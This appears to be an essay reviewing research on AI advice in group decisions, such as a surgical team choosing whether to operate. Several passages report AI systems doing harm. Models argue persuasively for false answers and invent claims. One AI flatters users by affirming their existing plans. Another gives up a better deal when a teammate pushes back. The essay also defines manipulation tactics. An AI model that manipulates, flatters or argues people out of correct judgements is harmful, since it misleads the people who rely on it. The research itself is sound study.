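In the third experiment, 86 people judged some photographs without the AI and some with its advice visible from the start. For the remaining photographs, they answered first and saw the advice only if the AI disagreed. The table shows each kind of error as a share of all decisions.

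| | Advice at once | Advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Followed wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the AI's mistake unaided, so saw no advice | – | 1.9% |
| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

Both arrangements beat working without the AI, but the difference between them could be chance. Holding the advice back reduced both ways of misusing it, but shared mistakes cancelled much of the benefit. When the AI was wrong, participants made the same error by themselves about 26% of the time, and in those cases nothing prompted them to look again.

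Answering first also made people stubborn. They kept a right answer 84% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it, but they also kept a wrong answer 41% of the time when the AI rightly contradicted it. Kokje and colleagues therefore suggest delayed advice for high-risk work, where scepticism is more useful, and immediate advice where saving time matters more. They add that if an AI is much more accurate than people, the greater danger is that people reject its right answers. The participants were not professional face examiners, and the AI made so few errors that the experiments could easily have missed differences in how people handled its errors.

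Showing an alert only when the AI disagrees would work badly in the hospital case. If the team settled on surgery, the AI would agree and no alert would appear, which the doctors might take as confirmation. If the software instead compared the AI's answer with each doctor's private judgement, only the junior doctor, who has the best reason to wait, would receive an alert.

An AI could also be more selective about when to disagree. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) models an adviser that offers or withholds a recommendation according to the expected loss, taking into account how likely the person is to accept it. This could spare a team some pointless interruptions, but when the adviser stays silent, the person's own decision stands even if it is wrong.

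### Facts and options before the verdict

Two experiments varied when an AI gave a team facts or ideas, but the AI made no recommendation in either. In *It depends on the timing*, Yan and Gurkan (2023) asked 47 teams of four to meet over Zoom and rank five energy drinks by likely profit. Each member had read only part of the information. A scripted chatbot posted three important facts, two minutes apart, starting either at the beginning of the 15-minute discussion or halfway through.

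Teams that got the facts early scored 8.24 out of 12, and teams that got them late scored 6.54. The published test statistic doesn't match its reported probability, but by a rough calculation from the averages and their spread, chance would produce such a gap about one time in 40. Members of the early teams also rated their teammates' information more highly. Yan and Gurkan suggest that the chatbot encouraged people to share what they knew by setting an example. The early teams also had longer to use the facts. No team worked without the chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether late facts helped.

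*Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 148 teams of three students who designed products, such as a combined backpack and pet accessory. Teams spent 15 minutes collecting ideas, 15 minutes choosing and developing the best, and ten minutes on a final review. An early group could use the language model DeepSeek V3.2 only while collecting ideas, and a late group only while choosing and developing them. On a scale of roughly 1 to 7, experts rated the creativity of the early group's products 4.88, the late group's 4.52, and those of teams with no AI 4.39. Teams that had the AI throughout did as well as the early group.

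The early teams had about 20 written ideas to choose from, while the late teams and those without AI had about four. When the late teams got the AI, many used it to look for new ideas and dropped most of their own. Each member queried the AI privately, and 9.6% of its late suggestions entered the final product without appearing in the team's chat, compared with 3.9% of its early ones. But the early teams wrote down only 1.3 ideas of their own on average, compared with 3.9 for teams without AI. The task had no right answer, and the AI's instructions changed from producing ideas to refining them, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

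These results support giving a team facts and options early, even if the recommendation comes later. If the AI can suggest transferring the patient to another hospital, it should do so while the doctors are still comparing options. Its choice of facts may still favour one option, so the doctors should write their private notes before they see the facts it has chosen.

A recommendation can still help after a team has made a provisional decision. The pairs who planned trips at Delft had already chosen a route when they saw the AI's advice, and it still improved their choices. But changing a route on a screen is easy, and a surgeon who has already called in the operating staff and told the family may find it much harder to reconsider.

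An AI could also choose when to give its recommendation during the discussion. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang et al., 2026) tested a GPT-5 facilitator that checked a group's chat every ten seconds and scored how helpful a contribution would be. It prepared a message only if the score exceeded 70 out of 100, and discarded the message if someone had written in the meantime. Groups with this facilitator agreed on the best candidate in a hidden profile task 56.5% of the time, versus 32.6% without it. But the facilitator never recommended a candidate. The study also didn't compare it with a facilitator that kept to a fixed schedule, so the improvement may not have come from its timing.

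Bad timing can annoy people. *PTFA* (2025) describes a facilitator that sometimes replied to every comment, asked for suggestions when the discussion was ending, and failed to answer direct questions.

### When there is no time

Time pressure can strengthen anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of their images. Under the limit, experts abandoned right answers no more often, but their errors were larger when they did, and the AI's estimate had more influence overall. Rosbach and colleagues describe earlier research as mixed, and in some experiments people relied on automation less when hurried. The experts in their study worked alone, so it doesn't show whether colleagues would catch such errors or spread them.

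A safeguard is worth its delay when:

fall in the chance of error × harm of an error > length of delay × harm per minute

Suppose that a wrong decision does 100 units of harm, and that two minutes of private writing makes a wrong decision three percentage points less likely. The writing prevents three units of harm on average. If the patient is stable and each minute of delay does 0.1 units of harm, the writing is worthwhile because the delay does only 0.2 units. If she is bleeding heavily and each minute does two units, the delay does four units and the team should skip the writing. A five-second question that made a wrong decision one percentage point less likely would still be worth asking, because it would prevent one unit of harm on average and the delay would do less than 0.2.

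When seconds matter, the team has to drop written judgements, enforced waits, second opinions and long lists of evidence. The leader can still ask aloud whether anyone knows something that isn't in the record. The hospital can put other safeguards in place earlier. Staff can ask every patient's family about blood thinners on admission and record the answer where the AI can use it. The hospital can set out which of the AI's alarms staff should act on at once, who decides, and which facts should make them stop. Teams can also rehearse emergencies in which the AI is wrong.

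Training probably won't make up for everything the team drops. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in which steps taken at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching people about their biases beforehand. A short rule that staff apply when making a decision, such as saying aloud before an operation whether the patient takes a blood thinner, may therefore work better than a general warning not to trust the AI too much.

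Hospitals should also be careful about what they call an emergency. The woman with the blocked bowel needs a decision tonight, but unless she suddenly gets worse, her doctors can spare two minutes to write their notes.

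## Whether the AI should argue for its recommendation in real time

Suppose the three doctors have shared their notes and the screen now shows the AI's recommendation to operate tonight. The surgeon asks why the operation can't wait until morning, and the junior doctor points out that the patient took a blood thinner. The AI could stay silent, only answer the question, or keep arguing for surgery until the doctors decide.

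### Informing, explaining, advocating and manipulating

An AI that informs gives the team facts, such as a blood test result, whichever option those facts support. An AI that explains describes how it reached its recommendation, including the reasons against it. An AI that advocates also defends its recommendation against objections. For example, if the surgeon says the patient's blood pressure is steady, the AI might reply that blood pressure can stay steady while the bowel loses its blood supply.

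An AI manipulates people when it changes their minds by means that would work just as well if its recommendation were wrong. It could flatter the surgeon, sound more certain than its record justifies, or bury the junior doctor's objection under 20 other points. A rule against lying wouldn't prevent the last of these, because all 20 points could be true.

### The arguments on each side

The case for advocacy is that teams often reject sound advice that nobody in the room can confirm. If the AI answers objections as they arise, members can test its advice against what they know. Sound advice should pass these tests more often than unsound advice, so argument should raise the share of right recommendations that a team follows (*p*) more than the share of wrong ones (*q*).

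The case against arguing in real time is that an AI that can answer any objection can also argue people out of correct ones. It writes faster than people can read and has more facts than they can check, so a doctor with a good point may run out of replies. Arguing would then raise *q* about as much as *p*, and the team would follow more of the AI's wrong recommendations.

Advocacy can help a team substantially only if the team often rejects sound advice. The invented deferential team already followed nearly every correct recommendation, so even perfect advocacy could add only 2.5 points to *p*.

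### Whether live argument favours the truth

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared true and false advice from an AI that argued its case. In the first three experiments, 671 American psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic, probability and general facts. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. GPT-4.5 then advised each student on five of the questions, and the students could change their answers. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up.

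The third experiment compared a live conversation with a message that only named an answer. For four questions, the AI was either always right or always wrong, and only some of the students learned which. On the next and last question, it always backed the wrong answer against a student who was confidently right. The table shows how many students gave up their right answer.

| | Bare answer | Live argument |
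|---|---|---|
| Student knew the AI had been right four times | 25% | 67% |
| Student knew the AI had been wrong four times | 6% | 21% |
| AI had been right four times, but student had no feedback | 19% | 38% |
| AI had been wrong four times, but student had no feedback | 16% | 48% |

The AI misled more students in every comparison when it argued for its answer in real time than when it gave only the answer. Feedback helped students a lot, and without it they followed an AI that had been wrong every time about as readily as one that had been right every time.

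Live argument looks better on the earlier questions. Among students who had no feedback and disagreed with the AI, a bare answer persuaded 25% when it was true and 32% when it was false. Live argument persuaded 81% when the AI argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Live argument therefore raised *p* by 56 points and *q* by 16. By the accuracy formula, it would improve decisions if the AI were right in more than about 22% of disputes. If *q* rose by 25 points, as it did on the last question, the threshold would be about 31%.

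These figures are the best support for the idea that conversation helps people sort good advice from bad, but Jones and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance. On the first question the gap was much smaller, 65% against 59%. The gap also depended on how sure people were. Across all four experiments, arguing for the truth gave the AI an advantage of about 17 points with people who were 90% sure of their first answer, but only about one point with people who were 50% sure, who presumably knew less that they could check its arguments against.

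When a team is unsure, live argument may raise its rates of accepting right recommendations (*p*) and wrong ones (*q*) equally. In that case, argument leads to more correct decisions only if the AI is right in more than half of disputes. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, the AI was right in about 62% of disputes. At that rate, if argument raised both *p* and *q* by 25 points, the team would correct 15 or 16 decisions per 100 disputes but get nine or ten others wrong. The added harm would outweigh the benefit if following a wrong recommendation did more than about 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

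### What a good record adds

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, other participants who defended whichever answer the researchers assigned them. The 263 decision-makers all learned after each question whether the adviser had been right. On the last question, the adviser always disagreed with them.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | GPT-5 persuaded | Human adviser persuaded |
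|---|---|---|
| Four right | 90% | 51% |
| Two right, two wrong | 55% | 45% |

A good record made the AI much more persuasive but didn't reliably do the same for the human advisers, possibly because they often couldn't explain even a correct answer. For example, one argued that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". The AI gave fluent reasons, and these and its good record made each other more convincing.

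Trusting an AI because it has been right before helps people when it is right again, but it also lets the AI talk them out of correct answers. In the first experiment, 24 students saw GPT-4.5 give four right answers and then argue against a correct answer they were unsure of. It persuaded 23 of them. People also trusted the AI before it had built a good record. When GPT-5 disagreed with them on the first question, it persuaded 83%, compared with 50% for human advisers. Students in the first experiment who had seen the AI make only errors rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them still followed it on a question they were unsure about.

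Human advocates' success also depended more on whether they were arguing for the truth. They persuaded 65% of people when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that strong advocates can make any case sound good. They cite earlier work by Khan and colleagues in which better debaters reduced the truth's advantage when people heard from only one adviser.

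Hospitals seldom provide the feedback that protected these students. If a patient dies after surgery, nobody learns what would have happened if the doctors had waited. A hospital that lets its AI argue should therefore audit the AI's recommendations and show the team how often it has been right on similar cases, because doctors can't judge its accuracy from how well it argues.

### How an AI out-argues people

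In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with talented or professional human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The three policy studies used AIs including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers told the AIs to persuade by giving information.

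The AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. It moved them 8.2 points more than ordinary participants did and 5.6 points more than the winners of a persuasion tournament. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Coaching then let 43 of them practise against the AI and study what it would have said in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points when they returned.

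The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers shortened and delayed its replies. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the AI wrote about 55 words per reply and answered after 92 seconds, it did exactly as well as the debaters.

The slower AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved opinions, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These are correlations, but they fit the finding that people could barely tell when a partner was making things up. The share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' feeling that their partner had lied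 or invented something.

The policy questions had no right answers, so the study can't show how many errors the AI persuaded people to make. It does show that an AI can be persuasive for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. The effect shrank from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but that is little help to a team that has to act the same night.

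A designer could limit the AI's replies to about 50 words so that the doctors could examine what it said, although this would also weaken its case when it is right. At ordinary speaking speed, a 294-word reply takes about two minutes, and four such replies would take eight minutes of the doctors' meeting. On a screen they would appear at once, and nobody could check them all. If one claim in ten were wrong, 37 claims would contain nearly four errors and 12 would contain about one.

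Each participant in these experiments faced a single adviser and decided alone. In a group, one member might refute the AI's argument for everyone, or be persuaded by it and then persuade the others. The closest test with real groups is the airline task, in which student teams could question Alex. Some teams still followed its wrong recommendation, but Alex was too old a model for us to infer how a team would fare against a modern AI built to argue.

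### When the AI gives way too easily

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI could persuade people to donate more money. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, participants gave 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had chatted about something else. Conversations with professional fundraisers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence.

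*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found no clear effect of AI advice on what people decided. Some of the 572 participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, either after discussing the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 or with another participant acting as an adviser, or without any discussion. They rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than a person's. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. The groups were too small to rule out an effect of a few pounds.

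Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to raise donations, while Maier and colleagues asked theirs only to advise. Maier and colleagues' AI affirmed what people already planned in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never challenged anyone outright. Asked directly how it would divide the money, the same model gave the charity all £97 in all 20 attempts, but when it named a figure in conversation, it suggested about £37, almost the same as the human advisers did. If a hospital asks its doctors whether they find the AI convincing, it may therefore learn only that the AI agrees with them.

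Deliberation in which both sides can change their minds is useful only if the AI concedes in the right cases, rather than always or never. Suppose an AI alone would get 90 of 100 two-option cases right, the doctors alone would get 80, and they disagree on 20. Exactly one side is right in each disagreement, so the AI must be right in 15 and the doctors in five. If the AI always gives way, the team gets five of the 20 right. If the AI never gives way and its answer is always adopted, the team gets 15. If it gives way in four of the five cases where it is wrong and in only one of the 15 where it is right, the team gets 18.

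Some evidence suggests that an AI instructed to argue for a position can still concede when it is wrong. In the study by Jones and colleagues, models told to hold their position abandoned it in 8.0% of the conversations in which they defended a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended the truth. Nearly half of these concessions concerned a single question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The AI had to argue that the starter would reach half its ten-day size on day five, and any student could show that the answer is day nine. GPT-5, however, conceded in none of its 702 conversations. This was partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that produced the most concessions, but a newer model may also follow an instruction to advocate so faithfully that it stops admitting mistakes.

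Other models back down when they are right. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) built the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, a test of 240 team tasks. The tasks draw on accident reports, clinical cases and existing tests, and cover eight parts of teamwork, such as resisting unsafe pressure, sharing information and handling conflict. Each model first does a task alone with all the facts, then in a team where nothing goes wrong, and then in a team where one member causes trouble. Only tasks the model can solve alone count towards its score, so a failure should reflect its teamwork and not its ability.

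Gemini 4 Argon scored highest of the 18 models, with 82.2 out of 100. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93% of the tests on unsafe pressure, but in negotiations with a pushy teammate they reached the best joint deal only 14% of the time. In one task, two groups had to divide supplies for a camping trip, and the best division was worth 39 points to the two groups combined. Claude Opus 5.5 found and proposed this division, but accepted one worth 37 when the other side threatened to walk away. The other side would have agreed to 39 if the model had repeated its offer. Across all the models, 86% of the runs that ended with the model giving in included at least one earlier objection.

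Claude Opus 5.5 gave in to the pushy teammate slightly more often when it reasoned more, in 96% of runs at high effort compared with 90% at its normal setting. People find these negotiations hard too, since only one of the 13 real pairs whose dialogues the researchers reused had reached the best deal.

The benchmark is weak evidence of how people would respond, because the troublesome teammate is a script that picks its next fixed line based on how AI judges labelled the model's last message, and the other teammates are language models. But it does give designers a reason to check what makes their AI concede, since a surgeon who raises her voice has given it no new evidence about the bowel.

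### Arguing for second best

An AI could also avoid conflict by arguing for an option that everyone can tolerate. Stein, Romeijn and Mäs examined this with a computer simulation in *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?* (2025). Six simulated members choose between options A, B and C, and the computer deals 90 arguments among them at random. If they knew every argument, half would prefer A, half would prefer B, and C would be everyone's second choice. "Advocates" pass on arguments for the option they currently favour. "Diplomats" do the same, but never argue for the option their listener currently likes least.

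| Groups in which everyone came to favour one option | Advocates | Diplomats |
|---|---|---|
| Members' interests differ a little | 95% | 16% |
| Members' interests differ a lot | 8% | 41% |

Diplomats agree more often when interests differ a lot because each side soon sees that the other's favourite is its own worst option, and the discussion moves to option C. When interests are similar, members' early views depend mostly on which arguments they happen to hold. In a group of advocates, a majority that forms by chance then quickly persuades the rest. Diplomats fail to agree in this case because they withhold arguments for an option from the members who rate it lowest.

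Members' interests conflict in this model, so they can agree only while some of them lack facts, which makes any agreement a kind of mistake. The hospital is different because all three doctors want the patient to recover, but two of the model's mechanisms still apply. A team of advocates can agree quickly because of which facts each member happened to know, and an AI that spares the surgeon unwelcome arguments withholds them from the person who most needs to hear them. The AI should therefore use tact in deciding how firmly to speak, but not in deciding what evidence to present.

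### Raising a concern in steps

Aviation and medicine already have a method for this, called graded assertiveness, in which a junior colleague raises a concern mildly and becomes firmer each time the senior person fails to respond. One version, PACE, has four steps: probe, alert, challenge and emergency. Suppose the doctors decide to wait, and a new blood test then suggests that the bowel is losing its blood supply.

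| Step | What the AI might say |
|---|---|
| Probe | Has everyone seen the 9.40 blood test? |
| Alert | It suggests the bowel may be losing its blood supply, so waiting until morning could be dangerous. |
| Challenge | Please repeat the test now and decide again by 10.15. |
| Emergency | The second result is worse. The consultant on call should join this decision now. |

The method exists because people with less authority often hold back. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which researchers asked 1,013 nurses and doctors what they would do if a doctor pressed for a lumbar puncture without a recent platelet count, which shows whether the patient's blood can clot. Only 79% said they would speak up.

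One of the benchmark's tasks is based on a 1978 accident in which an airliner ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The AI plays the flight engineer. The scripted captain keeps circling if the engineer only reports how much fuel is left, but agrees to land if the engineer calls for the approach to begin by a set time and accommodates his concern about preparing the cabin. Claude Fable 5.1 passed by recommending that the approach begin at once, with a ten-minute limit for preparing the cabin.

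In another task, the obstacle is a colleague's fear. The AI is the chief mate of a cargo ship, and the captain is asleep. The third mate has plotted a hurricane's path but won't share his plot, because the last time he woke the captain about the weather, the captain told him to stop panicking. Qwen 3.7 Max gave him reasons to call the captain, including the captain's own standing order. The third mate repeated his story, and the team decided to wait. Claude Opus 5.5 also began with reasons and got the same reply. It then offered to make the call with him and take responsibility for it, and he shared the plot, which put the ship about 22 nautical miles from the storm's centre by four in the morning.

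The researchers wrote the third mate's script so that only an offer to share the call would bring out the plot. The result therefore shows which models made that offer, but it doesn't prove that support persuades people when reasons fail. Offering support is still worth trying with people. The junior doctor may need someone to say "let's phone the daughter together" more than she needs another argument for speaking up.

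Graded assertiveness is a weaker signal of concern when an AI uses it. A junior doctor who challenges a surgeon twice risks angering the surgeon, so persisting shows that the doctor is serious. An AI risks nothing by persisting and could go through all four steps every night. A hospital should therefore let it move up a step only when the team has ignored a specific fact or a new fact has arrived. If the surgeon answers the point, the AI should go no further.

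### Four hard cases

Advocacy is easiest to justify when only the AI knows a decisive fact, such as a lab result that arrived a minute ago. The AI should state the fact before its recommendation and show where to find it, so that someone can confirm it. If the AI is recommending surgery, for example, asking the anaesthetist to open the result would do more good than giving three more reasons to operate.

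The team shouldn't ignore the result even if nobody can check it right away. Suppose the doctors think there is a 50% chance that the bowel is losing its blood supply, and that the result appears in 80% of patients with this problem and 20% of those without it. The result raises the chance to 80%. If there is also a 10% chance that the laboratory mixed up two samples, the figure is still about 77%. The AI can reasonably press the team until somebody has looked at the result and said what they make of it.

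If the AI instead has only the facts the team has but a better track record, that record is the main evidence it can add. Repeating its reasons would make one body of evidence feel like several. When the AI and the team disagree, it should quote its accuracy in past disputes rather than its overall accuracy. The hypothetical AI that was right in 90 of 100 cases was right in only 15 of its 20 disputes with the doctors, so it should quote 75%. It should state this figure once and ask whether the doctors know anything that the record doesn't reflect. If they don't, 75% is a good reason to follow the AI, and the hospital could decide in advance to bring in another doctor for such disputes.

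The AI may also be unable to show its reasons. A program might detect a pattern in scans that predicts trouble without anyone knowing which features it responds to. A language model attached to the program could easily write plausible reasons for the verdict, but they would be made up. Language models can make false claims even when they argue for a true conclusion. When Jones and colleagues had GPT-5 argue for the truth, it made at least one false statement in 4.8% of the conversations, often about how tall Everest would be if the Earth were the size of a billiard ball. The honest course is to present the verdict like a test result, with its error rate, and to say that no reasons are available. The AI can still ask for another scan or a second reader, but it can't argue for its verdict without reasons.

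The hardest case is a team that is right but can't say why. An experienced surgeon may feel that the patient is too frail for surgery tonight but be unable to name the sign she has noticed. She may well lose an argument with the AI, as many of the confidently right students did. So the AI should not assume that she has no reason just because she can't state one. It could ask one or two questions that might help her identify it, such as whether the patient has changed since the last examination.

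Confidence alone isn't a reliable guide either. The students got 45% of answers wrong even when they were at least 90% sure, although the researchers had chosen tricky questions and the students were not experts. A hospital that has tracked how often its surgeons' unexplained doubts prove right can use that record. Otherwise, the team can look for a step that keeps both options open, such as preparing the operating theatre and examining the patient again in an hour.

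### When to state, press, concede and stop

The AI should state its recommendation once to every team, after the private notes, together with the assumption most likely to be wrong. Whether to press after the team has disagreed depends on what another message would do. It is worth sending when:

chance the AI is right × chance the message corrects the team × harm avoided > chance the AI is wrong × chance the message misleads the team × harm caused + harm of delay

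Suppose the AI recommends waiting, the doctors want to operate, and the AI is right in 75% of disputes. Count a fatal delay as 100 units of harm and an unnecessary operation as 20, and assume the time spent arguing does no harm. Repeating the same argument would change the doctors' minds 10% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. The expected benefit is 0.75 × 0.10 × 20 = 1.5 units and the expected harm is 0.25 × 0.10 × 100 = 2.5 units, so the AI should not repeat itself. A new fact that the doctors can check might change their minds 40% of the time when the AI is right and 10% when it is wrong. The expected benefit would then be 0.75 × 0.40 × 20 = 6 units and the expected harm would still be 2.5, so the AI should present the new fact.

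If the AI recommended operating, even repeating its recommendation would do more good than harm on the same figures, because a fatal delay is so much worse than a wrong operation. But this assumes that the doctors have no good objection. Suppose the tablet lowers the AI's chance of being right from 75% to 30%, and the risk of bleeding makes a wrong operation as harmful as a fatal delay. Repeating "operate" would then bring 3 units of expected benefit and 7 of expected harm.

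The AI should concede when an objection removes something its recommendation depended on, and it should say what has changed so that the team knows which of its reasons still hold. It should not concede just because a colleague is senior or annoyed. It should stop arguing once the team has checked its main reason and responded to it, even if it still recommends something else. One line in the record is enough to note the disagreement, and the doctors can return to it if the patient gets worse. The AI should also stop arguing when time runs out and the team has to act.

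When the junior doctor mentions the tablet, the AI should say that its recommendation assumed the patient was not on a blood thinner, and give a new recommendation that takes the tablet into account. If the AI still recommends operating, perhaps because a drug can reverse the blood thinner, the doctors have a new argument to check with the pharmacist, and the AI has a reason to argue for surgery once more.

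## An AI that questions, dissents or moderates

An AI doesn't have to defend a recommendation to be useful in a discussion. It can also challenge what the team or another AI proposes, help a member who struggles to be heard, or manage the conversation. In the hospital case, it might take any of these roles:

| Role | What the AI might say |
|---|---|
| Devil's advocate against the AI's recommendation | The advice to operate assumes that the record is complete. What if it isn't? |
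| Devil's advocate against the majority | Two of you want to operate. What is the best case for waiting? |
| Support for a silenced minority | (Privately, to the junior doctor) Would you like me to raise your point? |
| Questions that draw out private facts | What has each of you learned today that isn't in the record? |
| Neutral moderation | You have discussed the scan for six minutes but haven't compared the risks of waiting. |

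Both kinds of devil's advocate would argue against surgery tonight, because the AI and the two senior doctors all favour it. If the doctors had leaned towards waiting, an advocate against the majority would have argued for surgery, and so for the AI's recommendation. A designer therefore has to decide whether the advocate should test the AI's recommendation or the majority's opinion.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

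*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research on human groups, which found that appointing a devil's advocate can lead a group to re-examine its assumptions and make better decisions. But dissent is most effective when the dissenter believes it. People who are only playing the role tend to argue less persuasively, and some worry about losing their place in the group.

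Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model could present genuine opposing views without risking anyone's standing. Using a model does remove that risk, but if the model is told to object to every recommendation, its dissent is assigned rather than genuine, whether or not models can hold beliefs.

An advocate that objects to every recommendation can help a team only through its arguments, because the objection itself doesn't distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose an AI's recommendations are right 80% of the time. After the advocate objects to one, the chance that it is wrong is still 20%. Now suppose that a second AI judges each case independently, and disagrees with 60% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones. In 100 cases, it disagrees with 12 wrong recommendations and eight right ones, so when it disagrees, the chance of an error rises to 60%.

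This is probably as close as an AI can get to sincere dissent, and it requires different information or different weaknesses from the first AI. The junior doctor's dissent is sincere in the ordinary sense, because she thinks the tablet matters and nobody told her to object. An AI might do more good by getting the team to listen to her than by raising its own objections.

### A devil's advocate in the chatroom

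Chiang and colleagues tested AI devil's advocates with 350 people recruited online through Prolific. The participants formed 120 groups of three, some of which lost a member during the study. As in the COMPAS experiment, participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a private prediction, saw the prediction of an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case in a chatroom and then gave a final answer. The majority's answer became the group's decision.

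The researchers gave RiskComp a blind spot by training it on data that left out Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences. It judged 66% of new cases correctly overall, but only 48% of cases from the missing group. None of the practice cases came from that group, so participants saw RiskComp get 75% right. They then judged eight cases, two of them from the blind spot. In the pool of cases the researchers used, RiskComp got 37.5% of the blind-spot cases and 62.5% of the others right.

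Twenty-four groups had no advocate. Each of the others had one of four versions running on GPT-3.5, which argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's first opinion and were either static or interactive. A static advocate posted three short criticisms at the start and nothing after that. An interactive advocate processed every message and replied in a sentence or two whenever someone gave a reason supporting the prediction or opinion it argued against.

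Only the interactive advocate against RiskComp significantly improved accuracy. Groups with this advocate scored 0.135 standard deviations higher than groups without an advocate (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269, p = 0.047). For a case that half of all groups get right, this is a gain of about seven percentage points, or about half a case more correct per group over eight such cases.

No version of the advocate significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong recommendations, although groups' over-reliance on AI was a main reason for trying one. The static advocate against RiskComp may have led groups to follow more of RiskComp's right recommendations (p = 0.062), even though it argued against them. People may trust a recommendation more once they have heard the objections and found them weak. Accuracy can improve without a reliable change in either following wrong recommendations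 or rejecting right ones, because small improvements in each can add up.

Most of the gain came from familiar kinds of defendants, where RiskComp was more accurate anyway. The advocate had the defendant's profile and RiskComp's prediction, but no information about the gap in RiskComp's training. Chiang and colleagues suggest giving an advocate that information. A hospital could give its advocate a list of facts the record often lacks, so that the advocate asks about medicines taken at home instead of looking for faults in the scan.

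The advocates that argued against the majority had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. Chiang and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's arguments were too weak to persuade a majority, or that the challenge made people less confident and less willing to talk. Discussions were shorter when the interactive advocate opposed the majority than when it opposed RiskComp.

Groups that had the interactive advocate against RiskComp performed best, but their members rated their own performance at 4.11 out of 5, the lowest average in the experiment. They rated the precision of their teammates' information at 3.94 and its usefulness at 3.82, compared with 4.39 and 4.41 in groups without an advocate. They also wrote about 200 more words. Chiang and colleagues think the constant argument caused discomfort or discord, even if it helped the decision.

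In the chats, interactive advocates sometimes invited particular members to give their reasons, although nobody had programmed them to. One corrected a group's misreading by pointing out that the defendant was 21, not a juvenile. But advocates also repeated themselves and asked about facts that weren't in the profiles. Some participants made fun of them or stopped replying, and one wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own".

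A p-value of 0.047 is weak evidence when researchers make many comparisons. Here, four advocates and three main outcomes gave 12 comparisons with the groups that had no advocate. If no advocate had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one test would still reach p < 0.05 about 46% of the time. The tests share data, so this figure is approximate. The result justifies a larger trial with a newer model. It might also be reason enough for a team that wants an AI advocate anyway to have it challenge the AI's recommendation rather than the majority's view. But the evidence is too weak for a hospital to rely on such an advocate to catch its AI's mistakes.

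### Speaking up for a junior member

An appointed devil's advocate can't voice a doubt that a colleague keeps to herself, but it might make disagreement feel more normal. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested this with 48 Korean participants in 12 groups. They randomly made three members of each group "seniors" and one a "junior". Each group decided whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The instructions steered seniors towards safe options and juniors towards bold ones. The researchers also told participants that the seniors would decide part of the junior's pay, although everyone received the same amount. Each group did one task without AI and the other with GPT-4o, which posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

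With the AI, juniors' satisfaction with the process rose from 3.92 to 4.68 out of 7, and their satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.08 to 4.96. Seniors' satisfaction also rose, but by less. Juniors' psychological safety, or how safe they felt to disagree, rose from 3.67 to 4.08, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

A junior who is afraid to speak could let an AI speak for her. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a member privately sends the AI a dissenting opinion, and the AI rewords it and posts it as its own. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this relay with 96 people in 24 groups, using the same tasks and roles. The AI also posted its own counterarguments so that seniors couldn't tell where a message came from,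 and only the junior knew about the private channel. All groups did one task without AI. For the other task, half the groups had only the AI's own counterarguments, and half also had the relay.

| Juniors' average ratings (1 to 7) | No AI | Counterarguments | Counterarguments and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

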